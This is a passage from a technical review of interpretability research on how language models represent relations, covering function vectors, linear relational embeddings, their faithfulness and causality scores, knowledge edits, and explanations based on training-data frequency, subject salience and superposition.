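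A simpler explanation is that the vector selects a task the model already knows. A vector taken from mixed examples would then combine two tasks without specifying when to do each, so the model would often give the right letter in the wrong case. Antonyms would work because finding an opposite is the same familiar task in both directions. Dong and colleagues inserted vectors into prompts that also contained examples. With four examples, using several vectors instead of one raised accuracy on the two-way tasks slightly, from 70.4% to 72.5%.

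### Does the vector contain the facts?

A vector could hold the mapping from subjects to objects, or it could select a mapping that the model's weights already store. For factual relations, the evidence strongly favours selection. A few examples about France and Japan contain no information about the capital of Mongolia, so a vector made from them can't either, and a model that answers correctly must have retrieved the fact from its weights.

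The vector's effect also depends on the subject. Todd and colleagues added the capitals vector to a prompt about South Africa and measured the change in each token's log-probability. The start of "Pretoria" gained 4.7, while "London" gained 1.3, even though "London" ranked near the top when they decoded the vector itself. The starts of "Johannesburg" and "Durban" gained about 4, so the vector's effect may be closer to "name a city in this country" than to "name its capital". In another experiment, they constructed vectors that decode to almost the same distribution over the vocabulary as the originals. For capitals, accuracy dropped from 83.2% with the original vector to 29.0% with the constructed one, so information about likely answers doesn't fully account for the effect.

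Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested vectors for 12 tasks on six versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average difference between runs with examples and runs without them. Accuracy on forming past tenses was at least 82% in every model, but accuracy on reversing the letters of a word never exceeded 39%. Accuracy on naming a word's category, such as "animal" for "dog", was 90.2% in the base version of Gemma and only 8.5% in the base version of Llama. Within each model, the vectors tended to work on tasks the model could already do without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87.

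That pattern fits selection, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Nadaf's prompts name the task, as in "The opposite of x is", and the score with the vector includes questions the model would have answered correctly without it, so some correlation is inevitable. The scores are also the best across many layers and vector strengths, which inflates them.

Nadaf also found that in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the logit lens could almost never decode the right answer at any layer when the model ran without it. In five of those ten, a small nonlinear probe did decode the answer, so the model already had it in a form the lens couldn't read, or at least had information from which the probe could compute it, before the vector was added.

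A vector may do more than select a task when examples define the task completely, as with an unusual way of labelling text. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads that recognise a task from heads that learn how inputs map to answers. Vectors from the recognition heads were much more effective in most of the models, though both kinds worked equally well in two Qwen models. But vectors from the learning heads worked better when the models had to write reviews, so these vectors might carry part of a new rule.

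The two readings make different predictions for an unfamiliar relation. Suppose we invent a code word for each of ten countries, including Poland, and put all ten pairs in the prompt. A model can answer questions about them by looking back at the examples. We then take a vector from that prompt, remove the examples, and ask for Poland's code. The model should recover at least some of the codes if the vector holds the mapping, but accuracy should fall to chance if the vector only selects a stored relation, because the model has none stored for these codes. These experiments don't test this, since their tasks were familiar ones or mixtures of them. If the vector only selects a relation, then for a real but obscure one it should help only with facts the model already knows, however many examples were used to make it.

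## How many relations can a linear map decode?

A linear relational embedding (LRE) consists of one matrix and one constant vector per relation. Its task is harder than an added vector's because it has to produce the object without using the remaining layers. Hernandez and colleagues calculated these maps from the model's derivatives at eight examples of each relation, rather than training them.

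### From a model to a matrix

Let s be the subject representation of Miles Davis, and F(s) the last-layer vector that GPT-J turns into a prediction after "Miles Davis plays the". With the rest of the prompt fixed, F is a complicated nonlinear function of s. Near any one subject s₀, a linear function approximates it:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output number changes as the j-th input number changes. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so J has almost 17 million entries. Multiplying out the brackets leaves a matrix times s, plus a constant:

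F(s) ≈ Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

Calculus guarantees this only for vectors close to s₀. Hernandez and colleagues proposed that, for some relations, roughly the same slopes hold for every subject, so that a map calculated from a few musicians would work for the rest. They computed J at eight subjects, each time putting the other seven facts in the prompt as worked examples, and averaged:

W = average of Jᵢ

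b = average of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

For most relations, the scores had started to level off by five examples.

The averaged matrix had a consistent fault: it changed the output too little. Transformers rescale their vectors at several points, so the slopes are a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. When Hernandez and colleagues measured the true change in F between pairs of subjects, it was 2.5 to 4.3 times what W predicted, depending on which of four relations they checked. They therefore multiplied W by a number β:

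LRE(s) = βWs + b

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rearrange the map in a way that makes the role of β clearer. Their version also applies β inside the constant, which the original formula doesn't:

LRE(s) = average of F(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first term is the same for every subject. If β is too small, that term dominates and the map gives nearly every subject the same object. GPT-J's results fit this. At β = 0 the map ignores the subject, and it matched the model's answer 17% of the time on average. The match rose to 43% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 2.25, then fell to 52% at β = 5. Hernandez and colleagues used 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J.

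They chose the layer at which to read s separately for each relation. For people and their sports, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers and then failed abruptly. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came straight after the name, the map kept improving in later layers. They tentatively suggest that late layers discard facts about the current word to make room for predicting the next one.

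### Several subjects, one object

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number in each vector represents a writer's nationality, and the second represents everything else about the writer. W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), b is (0, 5), and β is 1.

| Writer | s | Ws + b | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balzac | (2, 1) | (2, 5) | French |
| Hugo | (2, 4) | (2, 5) | French |
| Tolstoy | (−2, 3) | (−2, 5) | Russian |

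W keeps the first number and discards the second, so it maps Balzac and Hugo to the same point. A translation would leave them as far apart as they started. A matrix can extract the nationality from wherever the vector stores it and convert it into a form that the output layer decodes as "French".

A matrix can also reverse a direction, as antonyms require. GPT-J's map for antonyms matched the model on 69% of adjectives.

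### Two tests, and an edit

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the model have the same top token. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J got right, so in their experiments the model's answer matches the true object, at least in the first token. They averaged each score over 24 random choices of the eight examples.

A map could pass this test even if the model never used the directions that W picks out. The second test therefore runs the map backwards to change the model's answer. Suppose that s leads to the object vector o, and another subject s′ leads to o′. If the map is right,

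o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting the first line from the second removes b:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

So the change to s that should produce the new object is

Δs = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

To turn Miles Davis into a guitarist, they took o′ from a run on Cat Stevens and added Δs to the vector for Davis. GPT-J then continued the text with "guitar live with his band". The causality score is the share of such edits that make the first token of the new object the model's top prediction. In practice they left out the factor 1/β because larger edits worked better, so edits in GPT-J were 2.25 times the size that the fitted map implies.

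In the example with the writers, W has no inverse because it maps both Balzac and Hugo to (2, 5). A pseudoinverse gives the smallest change to a writer's vector that produces the desired change in W's output. To change the output from French to Russian, it adds (−4, 0), which moves Balzac to (−2, 1). W now maps Balzac's vector to Russian, and the second coordinate, which holds the other information about him, is unchanged.

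A real Jacobian has few exact zeros. Suppose the zero at the bottom right of W were 0.01, and the model's output differed from the map's by 0.1 in the second number. Inverting W would divide that error by 0.01 and move Balzac by 10 in the second direction, far more than the 4 that changes his nationality. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this with a low-rank pseudoinverse, which keeps only the directions that W stretches most. The number of directions they kept, called the rank, ranged from 17 for the gender of first names to 243 for antonyms. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues found the same problem in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), using small transformers that they trained on random facts, and their edits also worked best with a truncated inverse.

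### What GPT-J's maps got right

The dataset has 11,089 subject–object pairs. Six of the factual relations came from Wikidata and the other 20 from a dataset for testing knowledge edits. Hernandez and colleagues wrote the non-factual relations. The "bias" relations record stereotypes, such as the gender people associate with an occupation.

| Category | Relations | Pairs | GPT-J correct | Faithfulness above 60% |
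|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | 7 of 26 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | 5 of 8 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | 4 of 6 |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | 6 of 6 |

The last column counts the scores they list for each relation, which leave out one bias relation. Average faithfulness was 59% and average causality 81%, with a huge spread. These are some of GPT-J's scores in percent, along with the number of different objects in the dataset:

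| Relation | Objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98 | 94 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95 | 97 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88 | 99 |
| Person to sport | 5 | 76 | 94 |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 59 | 76 |
| City to country | 21 | 44 | 89 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41 | 27 |
| Product to company | 30 | 31 | 54 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14 | 39 |
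| Company to CEO | 287 | 6 | 31 |

GPT-J correctly named many of the chief executives (69 according to the main text, about 90 according to the appendix), but changing the layer or the eight examples didn't make the linear map accurate. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the model uses a more complicated, nonlinear method for such relations, and they noticed that the relations with the worst scores tended to involve names of people or companies.

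The full LRE was more faithful than four simpler alternatives in all four categories. The first alternative applied the output layer directly to s, as the logit lens does. The second added a constant vector, the average of o − s. The third fitted a linear regression to the same eight examples, and the fourth calculated an LRE from the subject's embedding before any layers had run.

Outperforming a constant vector is weaker evidence against Merullo and colleagues' proposal than it seems. Their vector acts late in the network at the answer position, after the model has brought information about the subject there, whereas the baseline must predict the final output from the subject's own position in one step. Regression was also at a disadvantage, since eight pairs of vectors can't determine a matrix with 17 million entries, while each Jacobian supplies a complete matrix. The embedding baseline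 is more informative, because its low scores show that the map relies on what the early layers add to the subject, not just on the spelling of its name.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for changes of word form in GPT-J and Llama-7b, the map's matrix did nearly as well without the constant.

A fitted map can also recover a fact that the model encodes but doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J on 11,891 prompts designed to produce wrong answers, for example by repeating that the capital of England is Oslo and then asking for the capital. The model ranked the true object first only 2% of the time. When they applied the LRE to the vector at the last mention of the subject, it ranked the true object first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time.

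### Why edits can succeed where the map fails

Causality exceeded faithfulness for all but two of the 46 relations with scores. The map from cities to their countries reproduced the model's answer for 44% of cities, but edits based on the same matrix worked 89% of the time.

Editing is easier than decoding. The experimenter supplies the new object's vector from another run, so the map doesn't have to find the object. The constant b cancels out, so errors in it don't affect the edit. After the edit, the model's nonlinear layers finish the computation. If Δs moves the representation of Paris far enough towards those of German cities, these layers can produce "Germany" even when the LRE would have ranked another token first. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and rank of each map to maximise causality, not faithfulness.

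So a high causality score shows that the model responds to the directions in W, but not that it computes the object linearly. An LRE can be useful for editing a relation even if it describes that relation badly. The edits worked better than writing the new object's vector directly into the subject's position, so they aren't just inserting the answer. On the relations that Hernandez and colleagues plotted layer by layer, the edits worked about as well as replacing the whole subject vector with another subject's. But that comparison doesn't show whether Miles Davis keeps his birthplace after an edit makes him a guitarist. The team checked that the edited model still wrote fluently, which is a much weaker requirement than preserving other facts about him.

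Causality scores can also be too low. An edit at one layer leaves information about the original subject in the earlier layers, and attention heads can carry it to the answer. In deeper layers, even replacing the entire subject vector stopped working, so a failed edit there doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong.

Across relations, the two scores had a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J and almost the same in GPT2-XL and LLaMA-13B. This figure overstates the agreement, because Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the scores agree as closely as possible. The correlation was 0.58 at β = 1, and 0.74 with β still at 2.25 but layers and ranks chosen for faithfulness.

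### What does 48% measure?

The headline figure of 48% is the share of relations whose maps work for most subjects. The scores for individual relations show that "most" means more than 60% of subjects, which is true for 22 of the 46 relations. Lowering the threshold to 50% raises the count to 31 relations (67%), while raising it to 80% leaves only 10.

The mix of relations matters at least as much. Hernandez and colleagues chose the relations by hand, and there is no agreed list of all relations to sample from at random. All six scored bias relations pass the 60% mark, but only 27% of the factual ones do. With the same model and method, a dataset with more factual relations and fewer bias relations would have produced a lower headline figure.

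The mark is also easier to reach for some relations than others. Four of the 22 successes have only two possible objects, such as "man" and "woman", so random guessing would be right about half the time. Twelve of the successes have ten objects or fewer, compared with two of the 24 relations that fell short. For 12 of the successes, GPT-J recalled fewer than 30 facts correctly, which left a small sample to test. Of the 13 relations with at least 100 correct facts, only native language and professional sport passed. The highest scores tend to come from the smallest samples, but sample size may not be the cause, because the relations with large samples are mostly factual ones with many possible objects.

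Capitals illustrate the problem. Rohweder and colleagues collected 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The open model OLMo-3-7B named all 22 capitals correctly, but their LRE gave the right answer for only 12. It was right for seven of the nine countries already in the dataset, but only five of the 13 they had added. Some of its wrong answers were famous cities, such as Paris for Morocco. These countries are harder than average because a large rival city competes with the capital, but the test shows how much a score near 90% can depend on the choice of countries.

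First-token scoring affects the headline result less than one might expect. Parents' names overlap the most, with the 962 mothers in the dataset sharing 380 first tokens. This makes a match easier, but the mother and father relations still score near the bottom. Among the 22 successes, only the relations linking singers to bands and people to universities have objects that substantially share first tokens. GPT-J's 64% on universities is hard to interpret because so many names begin with "University". Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. They also initially got perfect scores for presidents' birth and election years because the model and the LRE were both predicting a space. When they moved the space into the prompt, the scores were 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. Scoring complete answers requires a different method,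 which is part of designing the test suite.

Picking the best layer and rank for each relation could have inflated the causality scores, but it could also have lowered the faithfulness scores, since the best layer for editing may not be the best for decoding. Hernandez and colleagues read the subject at layer 2 for cities and countries.

In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) used one layer and one rank for all relations in a model, and tested edits on facts they hadn't used for fitting. They ran each object backwards through the map to get a direction, such as "located in France". They then subtracted the old object's direction and added the new one's at every layer, so that no unedited copy of the subject remained. The new object became more probable than the old one in 84% of cases in GPT-J and 78% in Llama2-7b. This test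 is more lenient than requiring the new object to be the top prediction. The method also can't handle one-to-one relations such as capitals, because the objects in the test half would never appear in the fitting half, and they chose the size of the edit by trying many values. Still, the result suggests that successful edits don't need a separate layer for each relation.

### Other models and other ways of fitting

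Hernandez and colleagues found that mostly the same relations were easy to decode in all three of their models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later tested the same factual relations in Mamba, a network that processes text without attention. Linear maps exceeded 50% faithfulness for 10 of the 26 relations in Mamba, 11 in Pythia-2.8b (a transformer of the same size) and 13 in GPT-J. Both the partial success and the failure on relations with many objects therefore extend beyond transformers.

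Rohweder and colleagues found much higher scores for some relations in OLMo-3-7B, a model released in 2025, than those for GPT-J. They tested 28 of the original 47 relations, including 25 factual ones. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for 15 of these 25 in OLMo-3-7B, compared with seven in GPT-J. It rose from 44% to 89% for cities and countries, and from 31% to 68% for products and companies. But it was only 5% for chief executives and 7% each for fathers and mothers. The same three relations had the lowest scores in both models.

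The improvement may not come from the newer model. Rohweder and colleagues chose both the layer and β separately for each relation, and they chose them to maximise faithfulness on the same subjects they reported. They also included facts that the model got wrong, counting a success whenever the LRE made the same mistake. Running GPT-J under exactly the same rules would show how much of the difference is due to the procedure. What the comparison does establish is that 48% isn't a fixed property of language models, while the failures on parents and chief executives survive a more generous procedure. (Why these relations fail is a separate question, as is whether each map is specific to its relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found that a collection of maps can share most of its parameters without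 much loss of accuracy.)

A low score might also reflect how the map was fitted. The map averages eight Jacobians, each describing how the model behaves near one subject. If the Jacobians vary between subjects, their average can be poor even though another matrix would work well for all the subjects. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) tested two models with a different probe, which compares whole probability distributions, and found linearity in several cases. Rewording the question had only a slight effect.

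Ravfogel and colleagues tried to get a better matrix by training one. For each relation in five models, they trained a linear probe to predict the output layer's vector for the first token of the true object. They used 80% of the subjects for training and the rest for testing. They repeated this with facts from Wikipedia that the models could recall, and in three models the probe ranked the right token first 53 to 55% of the time. Always giving the most common object would have been right 14 to 18% of the time. These figures combine many relations, so they don't show whether the hardest ones became decodable.

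A trained probe may learn the task itself. A Jacobian avoids this problem because it comes from the model's own computation. The two methods therefore complement each other, and the relation between companies and their chief executives would be a good one for comparing them. If a probe succeeded on unseen companies, that would show that the subject representation contains the name in a linear form and that the eight-example map had missed it. If the probe failed, the reason might still be a lack of training data, because nearly every company has a different chief executive and the probe would have to produce names it had never seen in training.

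## Why are some relations linearly decodable and others not?

In both GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B, linear maps work well for athletes' sports and countries' capitals but fail for parents and chief executives. Several differences between relations could explain this, including how often the training text mentions the facts, whether the subjects are famous for them, and whether there are two possible answers or hundreds. These differences tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell from a list of scores which one matters. For example, the name of a company's chief executive is usually mentioned rarely, isn't what the company is famous for, and is one of hundreds of possible names.

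### Facts that appear often in the training text

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often each subject appeared alongside its object in training. They studied GPT-J, OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B. The two OLMo models are older relatives of OLMo-3-7B, and their developers published the training text in the order used for training. The researchers searched about two trillion tokens and counted a co-occurrence whenever the subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. A passage with "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" counts even without a statement that he played one. They fitted LREs for 25 factual relations at each of eight points in OLMo's training.

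Causality, which measures how well edits based on the map change the answer, correlated strongly with the average number of co-occurrences per subject-object pair (0.82). It correlated less with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's pairs co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Some relations with fewer co-occurrences also scored well, but those above the thresholds did so consistently, even after only 41 billion tokens of training. A good map therefore seems to depend on how often the facts appeared in the training data rather than on how far training has progressed.

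Models may know frequent facts better, but a model can recall a relation well without having a good linear map for it. In OLMo-7B, causality correlated with accuracy at 0.74. Yet when given examples, the model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, while causality for that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues also found that maps fitted on facts the model got wrong worked about as well as maps fitted on facts it got right.

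The study used causality because faithfulness can be high simply because an early checkpoint may give the same answer to everything. But edits often succeed where the linear map decodes badly, so the study's result doesn't directly explain faithfulness. Its main causality score also appears to be lenient, since a separate "hard" version requires the new object to become the top prediction.

Rohweder and colleagues made the missing comparison for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. The rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.57 for object frequency, 0.46 for co-occurrence and 0.14 for subject frequency. Co-occurrence still correlated with faithfulness, but less strongly than object frequency did, which reverses the earlier order. It isn't clear what explains the reversal, because the two teams used different models, scores and kinds of correlation, and Rohweder and colleagues counted names that appeared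 anywhere in the same document.

The estimated probability that the model assigns to each answer's first token in general didn't predict faithfulness (−0.11). Parents' names suggest why common objects help but common tokens don't. The name of an actor's father may start with "John", a very common token, even if the full name hardly ever appears in print.

Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linearity, since testing this would require retraining models on altered text. They did use the quality of the maps to estimate frequencies. On held-out relations, the estimates of object frequency were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, but estimates of co-occurrence were barely better than always guessing the average. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 using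 Prince William as the subject and 131 using Prince Harry.

### What a subject is known for

Frequent co-occurrence might help because it changes the subject representation. If the model has read "Miles Davis" near "trumpet" thousands of times, the vector for Davis may favour "trumpet" before any question about instruments arrives. Rohweder and colleagues call this salience, and they built a tool to measure it, the entity lens. It is much like an LRE, but it replaces the prompt for a particular relation with a neutral one, "[name] is known for", and leaves out the constant:

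lens(e) = average of Jᵢsₑ

Here sₑ is the vector for the entity e at one fixed layer (layer 17 in OLMo-3-7B). Each Jᵢ is a Jacobian computed with the neutral prompt at a reference entity of the same type as e, such as another person. The output layer uses the result to rank all tokens in the vocabulary.

A second version, the contrastive entity lens, subtracts what the entity shares with the references:

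contrastive lens(e) = average of Jᵢ(sₑ − sᵢ)

For Russia, the subtraction should favour "vodka" over "Europe", which Spain and Italy would also evoke. But it can also push the correct answer down the ranking when the reference people share that answer. For 61 people whose native language is French, the median rank of "French" was 47 with eight non-French reference people and 665 with eight French ones. Without the subtraction, the median rank stayed between 55 and 82 regardless of the references.

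To score a relation, they ask the model the real question, note its answer, and look up that answer's rank r in the lens's list:

A = −median of log₁₀ r

For cities and their countries, A was −0.48, so the answer typically ranked about third. For chief executives, A was −4.50, so the answer typically ranked about 32,000th.

Across the 28 relations, the contrastive score had a rank correlation of 0.7355 with faithfulness. Removing the effect of the average number of subjects per object raised it to 0.757, and also removing the effect of general answer probability raised it to 0.784. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as people or countries, gave values between 0.70 and 0.80. The same comparison in seven models gave these rank correlations with faithfulness:

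| Model | Entity lens | Contrastive entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The logit lens, which needs no Jacobians or neutral prompt, beats both entity lenses in Qwen3 8B Base and GPT-J and roughly ties with them in Mistral. This result is still consistent with salience, because the logit lens also measures which tokens the subject vector promotes, but the entity lens isn't always the better measure.

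The correlations also depend heavily on technical choices. In Qwen3 8B Base, the correlation was only 0.34 with the original prompt. Adding a line break before the name raised it to 0.66, because vectors at the first position had abnormally large values. In OLMo-3-7B, the correlation would have been 0.416 without the correction to the misleading perfect scores for presidents' birth and election years. Both fixes are well justified, but the second changed the correlation considerably by correcting only two of the 28 relations.

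There is also some evidence for salience that doesn't involve the lens. Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject and checked whether it mentioned the object. It mentioned the country for 96% of cities, the sport for 69% of athletes, and the father for 11% of people. They compared these rates with the lens's rankings, but their published scores can also be used to compare the rates with faithfulness, and the rank correlation is about 0.70 over the 14 relations they tested this way. Capitals are an exception, because the model mentioned the capital for only 29% of countries, yet the map for capitals had a faithfulness of 88%.

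In another test, they kept the constant from a relation's LRE but replaced the part that depends on the subject with the neutral lens. This hybrid gave the right sport for 21 of 24 athletes, compared with 22 for the ordinary LRE and 6 for the constant alone. For 22 countries, it named 7 capitals correctly, compared with 12 for the ordinary LRE. So the neutral lens works almost as well as the relation's own matrix for sports, but for capitals the relation's own matrix contributes a good deal. The test goes beyond correlation because it changes part of the map, but it doesn't intervene on the model's own computation.

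Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decodability is largely a property of the subject's representation and not of the relation. This needs qualifying because, although the lens doesn't use the relation, its score depends on which answer the relation picks out. The relation between people and their sports has 95% faithfulness, while the relation between people and their fathers has 7%, so a good representation of a person can't be enough. Decodability would depend on how strongly the representation favours one particular attribute.

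If salience explains linearity, it should also predict which facts within a relation the map gets right. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues correlated the answer's rank in the lens with its rank in the LRE across subjects. The median correlation was only 0.235, with a range of −0.40 to 0.66. They attribute the low values to faults in the dataset, such as ambiguous names. They may be right, but until someone repeats the test on cleaner data, the evidence for salience mostly concerns differences between relations.

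### How many answers are possible

To see why the number of answers might matter, compare gender with mothers. If a map's output is o, the choice between "man" and "woman" depends on the sign of one number:

(u_woman − u_man) · o

Here u_woman and u_man are the output layer's vectors for the two words. The map's constant can make both words likely for every name, so its matrix only has to get one direction right. But a map for mothers has to produce a different name for almost every person. Jacobians from eight people help with a ninth person only if that person's vector already contains the mother's name, encoded the same way as in the other eight people's vectors.

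Rohweder and colleagues used a straight line to predict faithfulness from lens scores, then looked for relations far from the line. The table shows the gap between actual and predicted faithfulness, in percentage points.

| Relation | Subjects per object | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Name to gender | 9.5 | +29 |
| Person to university | 1.3 | +26 |
| Landmark to continent | 189 | +24 |
| Company to CEO | 1.0 | −26 |
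| Person to mother | 1.0 | −30 |
| Person to father | 1.0 | −38 |

They attribute the positive gaps to elimination, because a map can pick the right answer from a handful of options even if the subject isn't known for it. For parents and chief executives, the map fails even more often than the low lens scores predict. Across all the relations, the gap tended to grow with the number of subjects per object (rank correlation 0.60).

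The individual cases are less convincing. A landmark's continent is easy to predict partly because one answer dominates. Merullo and colleagues dropped this relation because the answer was Antarctica for 74% of the landmarks. Universities have many possible names, but these often start with the same token, which is easy to guess.

Gender is "easy" only compared with the lens's prediction. Its actual faithfulness was 53%, about what a coin toss would give, on fewer than ten test names. Whether it falls above or below the prediction also depends on the scoring. The +29 gap comes from looking up the exact word the model used. Elsewhere, Rohweder and colleagues list a much higher lens score for gender, which apparently accepts any word of the right gender. Their line, reconstructed from the published gaps, would predict roughly 95% faithfulness from that score, putting gender about 40 points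 below the prediction.

Having one subject per object doesn't make a relation hard to decode linearly either, since capitals have this property and reach 88%. The dataset has fewer capitals than chief executives, but capitals are also more famous and appear more often in text. A fairer test would keep the number of answers fixed and vary how well known the facts are, for example by fitting one map to famous mothers and another to obscure ones.

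### Can one vector hold many attributes?

Ravfogel and colleagues show that a large number of answers isn't an obstacle in principle. In their theory, a subject's vector contains all its attributes at once, and the question selects one. Suppose there are three relations. The vector for Miles Davis is then a stack of three blocks:

[trumpet | Alton | English]

Each block is a list of 1s and −1s that encodes one attribute. The network adds the relation to the stack as a number, and a feedforward layer then transforms every entry v in each block:

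max(0, v − f) − max(0, −v − f)

The penalty f is 0 for the block that matches the question and at least 2 for the others. The formula returns v unchanged when f = 0, and when f = 2 both terms are 0, so the block becomes 0. "Plays the" would therefore keep the first block and erase the other two. The feedforward layer contains no facts about Davis and works the same way for everyone.

For N subjects and R relations, the construction needs vectors with 6R log₂N + 1 numbers. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 6R numbers to each vector. In a trained network, the blocks can overlap, a form of storage called superposition.

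Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. The relations were one-to-one, so each had 4,096 possible answers. With large enough vectors, linear maps decoded every relation almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the maps. They then froze the network and wrote new facts into the subject vectors. The network answered many questions about these facts, so its feedforward layer had learned to select attributes, as the theory predicts.

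They also trained networks whose subject vectors stayed random, which forces the facts into the other weights. These networks could still memorise every fact, though for 16 relations they needed vectors of at least 512 numbers instead of 128. But a linear map could no longer read the answers from the subject vectors. Two networks can therefore recall the same facts perfectly while only one is linearly decodable. If a pretrained model retrieves chief executives from its weights only once the question is clear, a linear map from the company would fail even if the model could recall every answer.

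The theory also predicts what happens when the vectors are too small to hold everything. In a network with 16 relations and vectors of 48 numbers, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were the same subject's answer to a different relation, compared with less than 1% if errors were random. This suggests a test for real models. If parents' names are present but crowded together with other facts, a map for mothers that fails should often return the person's father, birthplace or profession, whereas if the names are absent, the errors should show no such pattern.

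The evidence from pretrained models is weaker, because Ravfogel and colleagues decoded their vectors without intervening on them, but it shows the same variety between relations. In Llama-3.2-1B, their probes found the right first token for 85% of spoken languages but only 30% of birthplaces. This difference could reflect either salience or the number of possible answers. Ravfogel and colleagues asked for parents' names when compiling their dataset, but the final set of relations leaves them out, so the relations that most need an explanation are missing.

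### Does the answer depend on the probe, the layer or the wording?

A map computed from eight examples may also fail where a better-fitted one would succeed. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* compares an LRE with a trained probe on sentences instead of subjects and objects. The questions concern a sentence's language, its tense, whether it is subjective, and whether it is true. The probe reads the vector s for the sentence alone and assigns each possible answer y a probability

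q(y) = exp(w_y · s + b_y) / sum of the same term over all answers

Training adjusts the weights w_y and b_y to match p(y), the model's own probabilities when it also sees the question. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model gives "past", "present" and "future" probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the probe gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The probe would pass a faithfulness test because both have the same top answer, but the divergence is 0.23. For tense, the probe's top answers matched the model's closely in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with scores above 0.9 out of 1, but the divergence was about 0.02 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma.

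At the middle layer of Llama, the probe's agreement scores ranged from 0.88 for subjectivity to 0.98 for language. The LRE came close to the probe only on truthfulness. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the LRE used five examples and a different prompt while the probe trained on thousands of sentences. Still, it shows that a failed LRE doesn't prove a relation is nonlinear. The comparison can't settle the question of chief executives, because none of these tasks has more than 20 possible answers.

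Language and tense were easy to decode in early layers, while truthfulness and subjectivity were easiest to decode in the middle layers. Comparing relations at a single layer can therefore favour some over others. Wording had a smaller effect, though Gemma's score fell by an average of 12.5 points when the instructions for identifying a sentence's language were in Italian or Spanish instead of English. The probe also recovered wrong answers, so linear decodability concerns what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is true. For example, Llama was slightly less accurate on subjectivity than always giving the most common label would have been, yet the probe matched its answers well.

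Linearity might still be an accident of how one network happens to arrange its vectors. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, show that, under certain conditions, it isn't. A model scores a token y after a text x by multiplying two vectors, f(x) · g(y). If we multiply every f by an invertible matrix M and every g by the inverse of M's transpose, all the scores stay the same, although every vector has changed. Now suppose that a relation was linear in the original model:

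f(subject + question) = L f(subject) + d

Multiplying by M gives

M f(subject + question) = (MLM⁻¹) M f(subject) + Md

The relation is still linear in the new model, but with a different matrix. Marconato and colleagues prove that when models make identical predictions, the parts of their vectors that affect predictions always differ by a change of this kind, even if the vectors have different lengths. Under suitable conditions, a linear property therefore holds in all such models or in none.

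The theorem doesn't specify which relations are linear. It applies only to pairs of models with identical next-token probabilities after every text, which no two separately trained models have. It also concerns final-layer vectors, whereas an LRE starts from an intermediate layer. Within those limits, it rules out any explanation that would let two models with identical predictions differ in which relations are linear.

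### Which explanations compete?

Frequency and salience are compatible explanations, and frequency may cause salience. Reading about Davis and trumpets together could make "trumpet" salient. One of Rohweder and colleagues' measures falls between the two. It is the share of documents mentioning a relation's subjects that also mention the matching object, and it correlated with faithfulness at 0.55. They didn't check whether the lens still predicts faithfulness after controlling for these document counts. If it doesn't, salience adds little to frequency as a predictor, though frequency could still act through salience.

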